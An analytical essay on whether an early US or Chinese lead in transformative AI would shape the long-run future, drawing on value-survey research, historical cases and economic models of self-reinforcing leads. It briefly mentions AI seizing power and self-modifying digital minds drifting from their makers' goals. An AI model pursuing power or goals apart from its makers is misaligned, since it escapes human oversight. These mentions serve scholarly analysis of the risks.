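Suppose the better outcome of the contest over AI is worth D more than the worse one, and an adviser has a probability q of picking the right side. Making the adviser's side win instead of its rival then has an expected value of qD − (1 − q)D, or (2q − 1)D. This is zero if q is 50%, however large D is, and a fifth of D if q is 60%. So evidence that it matters a great deal who wins raises D, but it doesn't help anyone choose a side unless q is also above 50%.

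People can predict better than chance over short periods. In 1940 it was easy to predict that a Nazi victory would be a catastrophe for Europe's Jews, because Hitler had spent years declaring his hatred of them and acting on it. The prediction didn't require tracing a long chain of consequences.

Forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead, though not equally fast for every subject. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Even 25 years is very short compared with the periods longtermists have in mind.

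Knowing why the past turned out as it did isn't enough to predict what will happen next. *Thinking Historically about the Future* (Gilman, 2026) describes how American social scientists of the 1950s and 1960s identified the forces that had made the West modern and expected them to do the same everywhere else. Gilman argues that they were mistaken because the West's path had depended partly on accidents. He recommends preparing for a range of futures, and warns that the one that occurs may not have seemed plausible to anyone beforehand.

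Someone who favors an American or a Chinese lead can therefore use each government's current behavior to make a reasonable case about the first few decades. A case about later centuries needs either a mechanism that would preserve the early difference or a reason to think that later changes would be as likely to increase the advantage as to reverse it.

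## Whether the values and institutions of different states converge

An early difference between two possible winners could also disappear because their societies would have converged anyway. People who expect convergence usually point to economic growth, competition between states, pressure from powerful countries or better moral thinking. Pressure from powerful countries differs from the other causes because it makes other societies resemble the winner.

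Two societies can change in the same direction without becoming more alike. If one starts at 20 on some scale and the other at 50, and both rise by 30, the gap is as wide as before. Scholars who disagree about convergence often mean different things by it, either change in the same direction or a narrowing gap.

### Economic development

According to modernization theory, economic development changes societies in much the same way wherever it happens. People leave farms for cities, stay in school longer and depend less on their relatives. As a result, they become less religious, value personal freedom more and want a say in government. Marx and Engels already believed in 1848 that trade and industry were erasing national differences.

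The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who built up the World Values Survey, gave the theory its best-known modern form. He argued that people who grow up without fear of hunger or violence care less about obedience and more about choosing how to live, so a country's values shift as secure generations replace insecure ones. Christian Welzel uses data from the survey, which has run since 1981, to argue in *Why the Future Is Democratic* that "emancipative" values, which stress free choice and equal opportunity, are slowly replacing authoritarian ones, and that this shift has gone furthest in Western societies.

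There is good evidence that different countries are changing in the same direction. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards more individualistic values between 1960 and 2011. Birth rates fall almost everywhere that people grow richer, and divorce becomes more common.

In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether countries had become more alike. They took the 40 questions about values that the survey had asked in all seven of its waves up to 2022, with answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries. For each question they calculated every country's average answer, then the standard deviation of those averages. The standard deviation would fall if countries were converging, but it rose for 27 of the 40 questions.

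The spread between countries grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience. It rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In each country's first survey, 39% of people in Australia and 32% in Pakistan named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% did in Australia and 49% in Pakistan.

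*Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) builds on this work and reports that variation across all 40 values rose by 28%. But the original paper gives 0.28 as the median correlation between a question's spread and the survey wave, which isn't the same as a 28% increase.

Income alone doesn't explain the gap in values between states. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the difference between them grew by half.

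The survey added countries over the years, which could have made values appear to diverge when they hadn't. But Jackson and Medvedev found the same pattern among 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Their values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and then the divergence seems to have stalled.

A stall is what we would expect if every country were heading for the same values at a different time. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024), in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, discuss this pattern among liberals and conservatives. Both groups move in the liberal direction along an S-shaped curve, but conservatives start later, so the gap widens before it closes. For illustration, suppose two countries follow the same curve thirty years apart:

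| Year | Support in the earlier country | Support in the later country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1% | 17 points |
| 30 | 82% | 18% | 64 points |
| 60 | 99% | 82% | 17 points |

A survey that has run for forty years could easily have covered only the period when the gaps widen, before they narrow. However, Pakistan's answers about obedience moved in the wrong direction for this explanation, and average answers in Asia and Africa to the most divisive questions hardly changed. An eighth wave of the survey began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned to run into 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. If the gaps have started to close, the results of that wave should show it.

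Talhelm suspects that many of the values and institutions of different states won't converge. He thinks modernization gives people more money and choice, which they use to express values they already had. His main evidence comes from China, where rice farmers had to share irrigation and labour while wheat farmers could manage alone. Between 1982 and 2020, incomes rose about a hundredfold in both rice and wheat provinces. Yet the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and an index of collectivism, based on measures such as divorce and three-generation households, rose from 0.18 to 0.38.

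This is weak evidence for a general theory. China has only about thirty provinces, so a change of this size could be due to chance. The rice provinces are also clustered in the south, which makes Kelly's warning about neighbouring places particularly relevant. Talhelm doesn't expect the seed model to apply everywhere. He thinks modernization has similar effects on behaviour that depends directly on money, such as living alone, but less predictable effects on beliefs about God or obedience.

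Newer work on manners suggests that societies are changing in the same direction more than they are converging or diverging. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked people how appropriate it was to do things like sing, argue or eat in places like a library or a bus. They compared the answers from 22 societies with a survey from about twenty years earlier. People had become more accepting of crying in all 22 societies and of listening to headphones in 21, and less accepting of arguing in almost all of them. But the changes were small, and norms had differed little between societies in the first place. Agreement about manners, such as not kissing in a job interview, is also weak evidence about whether governments will come to treat their opponents alike.

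Institutions have converged even less reliably than values. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997) that growth did not make dictatorships much more likely to become democracies, but made existing democracies far more likely to survive. No democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed in *Income and Democracy* (2008) that although rich countries are more often democratic, countries that grew faster after 1960 did not become more democratic than those that grew slowly. They suggested that events centuries ago had put some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies as they grew rich, but the Chinese Communist Party still governs alone after four decades of rapid growth.

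In *World Value Drift*, the economist Robin Hanson offers one reason to expect more convergence than the surveys show. He suggests that elites around the world are probably much closer to the Western trend than their fellow citizens, and that everyone else tends to follow elites eventually. This is a conjecture, but if it's right, it would be important for AI, which small groups of officials and engineers control.

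William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that any trend that depends on the modern economy may stop when the economy changes. If liberal values spread because industrial societies did better when they educated their workers and gave them some freedom, we have no reason to expect the trend to continue once human labour has no economic value. Modernization theory is therefore weakest for the period after transformative AI arrives.

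### Competition

Competition could make states alike even if nobody wanted the result. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The presence of competition alone does not make a future evolutionary, since a government might set up markets or elections on purpose. The term also excludes compromises that leave everyone a little disappointed.

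The spread of farming is Assadi's main historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers usually won when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move, die or take up farming.

States have copied each other under similar pressure. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, a new government there imported German methods for its army and British ones for its navy. In the twentieth century, central planning failed to keep up with markets, and the Chinese Communist Party began to allow private business in 1978. Vietnam's followed in 1986. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Chinese officials urging Cuba to adopt market reforms. It argues that if markets work better for some problem, any other solution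 to it is likely to be temporary.

But these cases also show how narrow the effect can be. Competition forces a state to adopt what it needs to survive but leaves it free to differ in everything else. Japan kept its emperor, and China and Vietnam kept one-party rule.

Scholars disagree about whether a state needs liberal democracy to survive. Francis Fukuyama argued in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) that liberal democracy had defeated its rivals because it satisfied people better and suited a modern economy. The historian Azar Gat replied in *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers* (2007) that Germany and Japan were efficient enough but lost the Second World War mainly because they were too small, while the United States combined democracy with the resources of a continent. On Gat's account, democracy owes much of its success to the accident that the largest industrial power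 was democratic. A large authoritarian state with a market economy, such as China, would be a much better test of whether states need democracy than the Soviet Union was.

Competition also seems fairly weak at present, and Assadi gives two reasons why this may be temporary. First, people in rich countries live far above subsistence, so they can keep inefficient practices, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than coal. If growth eventually reaches a limit while populations keep rising, that surplus could disappear. Second, technology now changes so fast that no set of institutions has time to spread everywhere before conditions change again. If technology stops advancing, selection will have enough time to take full effect.

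Three things could stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban profitable but unwanted practices. States could do the same through strong agreements, as they did when they agreed to stop using the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its rivals, as the foragers of the Andaman Islands could until farming societies had ships that could reach them.

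Assadi turns this into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

The bound assumes that competition will certainly decide the future if none of the three conditions holds. It also excludes extinction and a seizure of power by AI, so anyone who gives those outcomes a probability of 10% should multiply the result by 0.9. With illustrative values of 70%, 60% and 50%, the bound is 21%. It would fall below 1% only if the three probabilities were about 21% each, or if some of them were much lower. Assadi does not recommend particular numbers, and the formula is meant to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility.

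An evolutionary future would erase much of the effect of an early lead in AI, but through a kind of convergence that nobody would welcome. Assadi imagines digital minds that copy and modify themselves to do better at their jobs. After enough generations, they might no longer share the goals of their makers, whether American or Chinese. In one extreme version, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, they lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete.

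Some early choices can survive selection, however. Assadi acknowledges that constitutions and religions have lasted without any obvious competitive advantage, and quotes John Adams's 1787 prediction that American institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years.

Competition can erase the winner's values only while the winner has competitors. If the first state to build transformative AI used it to form a world government, it would meet one of Assadi's conditions for escaping competition, and its choices could then matter a great deal. So the larger the winner's lead, the less we can rely on competition to make it unimportant which state won.

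### Pressure from the strong

Powerful states have often made weaker ones adopt their values, and Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the most admired example. British ships carried more enslaved Africans than any other country's in the late eighteenth century. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and the Royal Navy spent the next sixty years suppressing other countries' slave trading. It seized about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign and that it cost nearly 2% of national income a year.

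Brazil stopped importing slaves under British pressure. Its government banned the trade in 1831, mainly to satisfy Britain, but then let it continue. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and attacked slave ships. Brazil passed a new law within months and this time enforced it. Imports fell from more than 50,000 people a year in the late 1840s to almost none by 1852.

Napoleon's decisions about slavery also followed the balance of power. He restored slavery in France's colonies in 1802, eight years after the revolutionary government had abolished it. In March 1815, back from exile and in need of British goodwill, he banned the French slave trade. He probably would not have done so if he had still dominated Europe.

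Historians disagree about whether Britain was bound to turn against slavery. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that it did so because the sugar colonies were in decline and industrial capitalism no longer needed them. If he was right, other industrial countries would probably have turned against slavery for the same reasons. A commenter on *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* similarly holds that people are now rich enough to afford the "luxury" of banning slavery.

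Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) did lasting damage to Williams's case by showing that the British slave trade was still large and profitable when Parliament ended it, so the country acted against its economic interests. The abolitionist movement therefore explains more of the outcome, and Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the movement owed a lot to circumstances. A small network of Quakers and evangelicals started it in the 1780s, just after Britain lost its American colonies. Opposing slavery gave Britons a way to recover their moral standing, and Caribbean planters had lost their natural allies in Virginia and the Carolinas. MacAskill relies on this work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was not inevitable.

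There is better evidence that abolition was inevitable than Williams's economic argument. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, Pennsylvania began gradual emancipation in 1780, Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, and enslaved people in what is now Haiti freed themselves by force in the 1790s. These events weren't independent, since the same religious and political ideas circulated around the Atlantic. Korea is stronger evidence because its court freed about 66,000 government slaves in 1801 without any British pressure.

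On the other side, wealth and machinery don't end slavery by themselves, and industrial economies have used forced labour on a large scale. Nazi Germany had more than seven million foreign workers in 1944, most of them there by force, and the Soviet Union sent millions of prisoners to labour camps. Brown's evidence strongly supports the view that abolition could have come decades later, but gives weaker support to the view that slavery might still be legal across much of the world today. Even a fifty-year delay would have meant slavery for millions more people.

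Germany and Japan changed even faster after 1945. In a 1951 poll by the Allensbach Institute, only about 2% of West Germans said the present was the best time Germany had known in that century, while more than 40% chose the peacetime years of Nazi rule. By 1963 over 60% chose the present. Years of rapid growth helped, but the Western allies had also banned the Nazi Party and supervised the writing of a democratic constitution. The Soviet Union imposed communism in its own zone, so each part of Germany got the kind of political system its occupiers had.

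Seva Gunitsky found this pattern across the twentieth century in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014). Democracy spread after 1918 and again after 1989, when democratic powers had won. Fascism spread in the 1930s, as Germany recovered and the democracies struggled with the Depression. Democracy and communism both spread after 1945, when each had a victorious power behind it. The victors spread their systems through force, trade and aid, and other countries also copied whichever system seemed to be succeeding.

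Attempts to impose democracy by force often fail, as in Afghanistan, where the American-backed government collapsed in 2021. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten concluded in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) that foreign powers that overthrow a government rarely produce a democracy, except in countries that already have favourable conditions such as wealth. West Germany and Japan were unusually good candidates because they had industry, educated populations and some experience of elections.

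People who conform under pressure may come to believe in what they are doing. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, which had made polygamy a central part of its religion. Under heavy pressure from the American government, its president announced in 1890 that God had told him to end the practice, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. The same process may have produced much of what now looks like worldwide moral agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War.

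Less forceful influence also follows the boundaries of power. Talhelm reports that values converged among members of the European Union between 1992 and 2011, while the gap between members and other European countries widened. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) found that European values had diverged along a geopolitical divide that formed after communism collapsed. In the 1990s, Samuel Huntington predicted that the West and other civilizations would drift apart, partly because he expected American power to decline.

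If values converge because strong states shape the values of weak ones, that supports the case for trying to win the race. Later agreement with the winner wouldn't be evidence that the world would have reached the same values anyway. If the world had converged on the values of a Chinese-led order, people might also see their history as moral progress.

### Reflection

Someone who accepts all this could still expect people to agree once they can think more clearly. AI might give everyone far better information and advice, and time to follow arguments to their conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would then reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and also want to act on it. A surprising number of readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would do so under the right conditions. If these readers are right, it hardly matters in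 the long run which state builds transformative AI first.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. This gives them a reason to hope that people in different countries will come to agree about ethics, much as they agree about physics because they study the same world. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Testing Moral Progress*, the philosopher Michael Huemer points out that attitudes to war, slavery, torture, women's suffrage and colonization have all moved in one coherent direction for centuries in nearly every society, which he says is "not a random walk".

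Values could converge even if moral realism is false. Assadi suggests that a socialist and a conservative may disagree mainly about which policies reduce poverty, and better social science could settle that. Some kinds of argument may also persuade people almost everywhere. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) tests the theory that moral norms change because of arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, using 33 issues and surveys from 94 societies.

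Practical pressures could narrow the possibilities further. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* defines a moral endpoint as a position from which no further progress is possible by its own standards. A position that depends on a mistake about how the world works is unlikely to be one, because people who hold it will keep running into failures. Positions must also be internally consistent. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi taught that human nature is bad and that rituals improve it. Someone who decides that human nature is good has little reason to keep the rituals, so two beliefs that look independent tend to change together. If facts and consistency rule out nearly every position, the remaining futures might differ only in minor details.

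MacAskill and Moorhouse are not convinced that values will converge. They think present agreement is shallow because nearly everyone wants health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. People who care only about pleasure and people who care about satisfying desires both want to cure malaria. With vastly greater resources, the first group might aim for a state of undisturbed bliss in which nobody wants anything in particular, which the second would regard as a terrible waste. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may not have had the chance to diverge. Two people who start at the same spot and walk in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

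They think of reflection as at least partly a random walk, and a simple model illustrates the dispute. Suppose two societies begin with the same values and each takes one step up or down a scale at random in every period. After 10,000 periods they will typically be about 140 steps apart, and the typical distance will keep growing. Now suppose that something also pulls each society 1% of the way back towards the same fixed point in every period. Wherever they started, the typical distance between them will eventually settle at about 10 steps. So a weak pull is enough to keep societies' values close, provided that it draws them all towards the same point. If there are several such points, a society's starting values may determine which one it reaches.

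Huemer's evidence suggests that something has pulled societies towards liberal values. But the same history could also be explained by a single wave of liberal values that spread with Western power, or by the shared effects of industrialization. Societies that traded with and conquered one another don't provide independent evidence of convergence. The trend also has exceptions, such as factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this may be because much past progress depended on victims who could protest and organize, which farmed animals can't do. Digital minds couldn't do so either if their designers made them content to serve.

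Better advice won't necessarily help, because people choose their advisers. Politicians hire experts to carry out their programmes and seldom to question them. Many people also would not want to act on the views they would reach after long reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone buying their partner a birthday present. Most people would still buy it even if they suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer give their partner's interests any special weight.

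Their central argument is that people may fail to converge whether or not moral truths exist. If such truths exist, they may seem so strange that people refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If they don't, nothing guarantees that different people will reach the same conclusions on reflection. Even two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are best, and on what kind of mind produces them most efficiently. If nearly all the value lies in a narrow range of futures, agreement on the main principles would not be enough.

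The same argument is a problem for anyone who thinks their own nation's victory would secure a nearly ideal future. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a shared background, whether human or national, is specific enough to lead people to the same answer on such detailed questions. If something in the world itself leads reflective people to agree, it should do so for Chinese and American thinkers alike; otherwise, Americans will end up disagreeing with each other as well. But this applies only to the fine details of an ideal future. States can differ for a long time on much cruder questions, such as whether a government jails its critics.

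*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* considers the contest with China. American and Chinese societies might both build AI that develops towards the same moral endpoint, while Nazi society would have reached a different one. In that case, it would make no difference to the distant future which of the two countries built it first. But the writer guesses that there is more than one endpoint and that we are close to the line between them. Neither the essay nor anyone else offers evidence for where that line falls.

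### Trade between groups that still disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. People with different moral views can make trades that each side thinks improve the world. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie promises not to litter.

On a cosmic scale, groups with different values could gain enormously from making deals. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognizably human civilization, and a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. For example, those who value bliss and those who value wisdom might create beings who have plenty of both. AI could help find and enforce such deals.

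Trade works badly between groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two religions that each want to use every galaxy to worship their own god have little to offer each other, even though their values may look very similar. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this problem to grow, because very rich people will tend to spend extra wealth on whatever they never get enough of.

Trade also requires that people with different views still have something to trade. Suppose that one person in a thousand would reach the best moral view and act on it. If ten people chosen at random held all the power, there would be about a 1% chance that any of them was such a person. If ten thousand people shared power, at least one of them almost certainly would be. Rulers are not a random sample, though, and those who win a struggle for power may be less likely than average to want what is good for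 everyone.

This is a reason to care how the winning state distributes power, even for someone who doesn't know which values are correct. A state that left other countries and its own minorities with property, votes and the freedom to bargain would keep more possibilities open than one that did not. Democracy doesn't guarantee this, because a majority could ban something that it cares little about but a minority values above everything else, and then no trade could take place.

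Threats are the other danger. Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not, so Alice could threaten to torture large numbers of them unless Bob hands over his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he would have been better off if Alice had never existed. People who hold good values may also be less willing to make threats, which would put them at a disadvantage even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

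Threats that people carry out could be far worse. If suffering is a hundred times as bad as the happiness the same resources could produce is good, then using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel the value of everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem closely, and researchers are reluctant to publish on it for fear of giving people ideas. A single dominant state might stop everyone else from threatening each other, but they would then have no protection against its own threats.

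## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting power

A state could use AI to dominate the others only if premise 1 holds and the state's early lead becomes lasting power. Most technological leads have faded as other countries copied the technology, so supporters of the race need a reason to think AI would be different.

### What happened to earlier leads

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that technologies usually diffuse from their inventors to everyone else. He writes that Thomas Edison may have won the "race" for electricity, but Edison's descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars without changing the balance of power. Britons and Americans did most of the early work on computers, yet Taiwan is now the world's centre of chip manufacturing.

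Alexander treated nuclear weapons as an exception because a country either has them or doesn't, whereas a country that is behind in stealth technology just has planes that are easier to detect. He expected AI to be more like stealth technology, so a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI and could advance by stealing or copying. This would be wrong in a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves itself so quickly that a country six months ahead might gain fusion power and starships overnight. Alexander doubted that this would happen, partly because progress in AI often depends on the available computing power.

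His examples show that leads in civilian technology eventually close, but a lead can have large effects before then, for example if the country has to fight a war. American firms dominated car making for about half a century. In the Second World War the US Army moved its supplies by truck, while the German army used more than two million horses. Germany also had less oil and a smaller economy, so the American lead in car making explains only part of this difference.

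Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution is a harder case for the diffusion view, because it covered many technologies at once. Paul Bairoch estimated in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982) that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 2% in 1750 to 23% in 1880. Armed British steamships helped force China to open more ports to foreign trade in 1842, and by the early 1920s Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's people.

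Britain tried to stop other countries from catching up. The law barred skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and banned the export of many kinds of machine until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned to run cotton machinery in Derbyshire, sailed to America and rebuilt the machines there largely from memory. On Bairoch's figures, the United States had overtaken Britain in manufacturing by 1900 and Germany had done so by 1913. Most of the British Empire became independent in the two decades after 1947.

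Industrialization, the benchmark for transformative AI, gave Britain about a century of exceptional power before the advantage faded. Some effects have lasted longer, such as the use of English around the world. But even at its height, Britain produced only about a tenth of the world's output. An AI leader that produced most of the world's output would be in a much stronger position.

### How one country might outgrow the rest

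Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" refers to what a state could do, whether or not it chooses to. People usually imagine a military advantage, as in Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War. Tom Davidson describes an economic one in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country that came to produce nearly all of the world's output might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson sets aside the possibility of other countries going to war to prevent this.

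The first of Davidson's two arguments is that AI could make economic growth speed up. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, might change this. A country now has to wait decades to turn extra income into more adult workers, but with AGI it could spend the income on chips and robots that do the same work. These would increase its output, which would let it buy more chips and robots.

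He illustrates this with a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the time in years, and k determines how much size increases growth. Suppose the leader starts twice as large as its rival, so it initially grows at 4% a year while the rival grows at 2%. The leader will be six times as large as the rival after 20 years and 26 times as large after 24. In year 25 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so the formula must fail before then, but by that time the rival could already be insignificant.

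Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges. Even if it did, countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output to start with, either alone or with allies.

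Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. America's 25% share can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's could, from 1:3 to 8:3, which would give it 73%. China could also pass 50% if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge amount of new industry. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

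No country makes everything it needs. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave their shares of world output unchanged. A country whose economy doubled every year would recover from that loss in about 19 months, and might think dominance was worth it. It could also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate deals that kept it ahead.

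Diffusion is a stronger objection, and the one Davidson is most unsure about. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any AI that a company sells access to, and buy chips and robots to take apart.

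Businesses in the leading country would also have good reasons to spread the technology. If American AI could do any mental work but most of the world's factories were still elsewhere, American companies would compete to sell its services to, say, German manufacturers. The AI would tell German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already had. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to ban sales that made its own country richer.

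One reply is that other countries might be unable to copy technology designed by superhuman AI, because no human engineer could understand it. But a follower might have its own AI that could. The disagreement is then about how far behind the follower's AI would be, and whether the leader would sabotage it before it caught up.

Another objection is that the first exclusion would set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

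Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same to the United States and its allies. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI to control the economy. That should worry people who want America to win for the sake of democracy, because a government that could block so much profitable trade would have far more control over its citizens than the American government has now.

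Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it had $1 trillion of robots and factories and nine months before its rivals caught up. If its equipment doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by then, more than the roughly $400 trillion everyone else has. He thinks this is unlikely, but he raised his estimate of the probability after publishing the essay.

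Davidson's second argument is that a leader could take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would be richer than all the others combined. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, but an overwhelmingly powerful state might ignore it. If each country took a share in proportion to its economy, a leader with 60% of world output would still have 60% afterwards. Expanding into space would make the leader more dominant only if the first to arrive could take more than a proportional share, though it might make an existing lead permanent.

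### A model of when a lead feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, uses a mathematical model to study when a lead fades and when it grows. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself economically until the follower can no longer catch up. It differs from a decisive strategic advantage because a state could be a hundred times richer than its rival and still be unable or unwilling to coerce it.

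The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap is in how good their AI is, the deployment gap is in how widely their economies use it, and the hardware gap is in the chips, data centres and electricity they have to run it. Each gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests. But the gaps also widen one another. Using AI more widely produces data and experience that improve the technology, better technology encourages more businesses to use it, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

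Suppose that there is plenty of hardware and the leader's initial head start is over. Let T be the technology gap and D the deployment gap, both on a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps represent equal multiples. Then, in each year:

change in T = βD − aT

change in D = ρT − bD

β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology widens use. The fading rates a and b measure how quickly each gap would close by itself.

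The technology gap grows if βD is more than aT, which means that D/T is more than a/β. The deployment gap grows if ρT is more than bD, which means that D/T is less than ρ/b. Both can grow together only if a/β is less than ρ/b, or equivalently:

βρ > ab

So a lead of any size grows if the product of the two feedbacks exceeds the product of the two fading rates. Otherwise, it eventually disappears.

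Hardware changes the result because a country can't run more AI than its chips allow. Let c be the rate at which the hardware gap fades, and μ a measure of how much extra income speeds up hardware production. If investment responds quickly, the main condition for a growing lead becomes βμ > a(c − μ). The table applies both conditions to three of the scenarios for which Sytsma gives illustrative values.

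| Scenario | Feedbacks multiplied (βρ) | Fading rates multiplied (ab) | Lead with ample hardware | Lead with scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Grows | Grows (0.09 > 0.02) |
| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | Grows | Fades (0.01 < 0.015) |
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | Fades | Fades (0.0005 < 0.06) |

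In the flywheel scenario with ample hardware, a leader that was 10% ahead in both technology and deployment would be about 23 times ahead in each after five years. In the "stable gap" scenario, a chip shortage makes the lead shrink instead of grow, but so slowly that it would take about 30 years to halve. A shortage can also hurt the follower more than the leader, if the leader reinvests enough of its income in chips and power stations.

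All three scenarios assume that the technology gap would close by itself. But the gap widens if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, and it always makes the lead grow within the ranges of values he considers.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. In each of the eight combinations, the two sides converged in about 20% of runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the combination, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower within 20 years. That would require it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30%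 richer after 20 years.

A longer head start made the extreme outcome more common but had almost no effect on how often the two sides converged. In the model, whether a lead lasts depends on how strong the feedbacks are, and the lead's initial size mostly affects how soon it becomes enormous.

These shares of runs are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose. He drew the rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so he built self-reinforcing AI progress (an intelligence explosion) into about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. It was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap.

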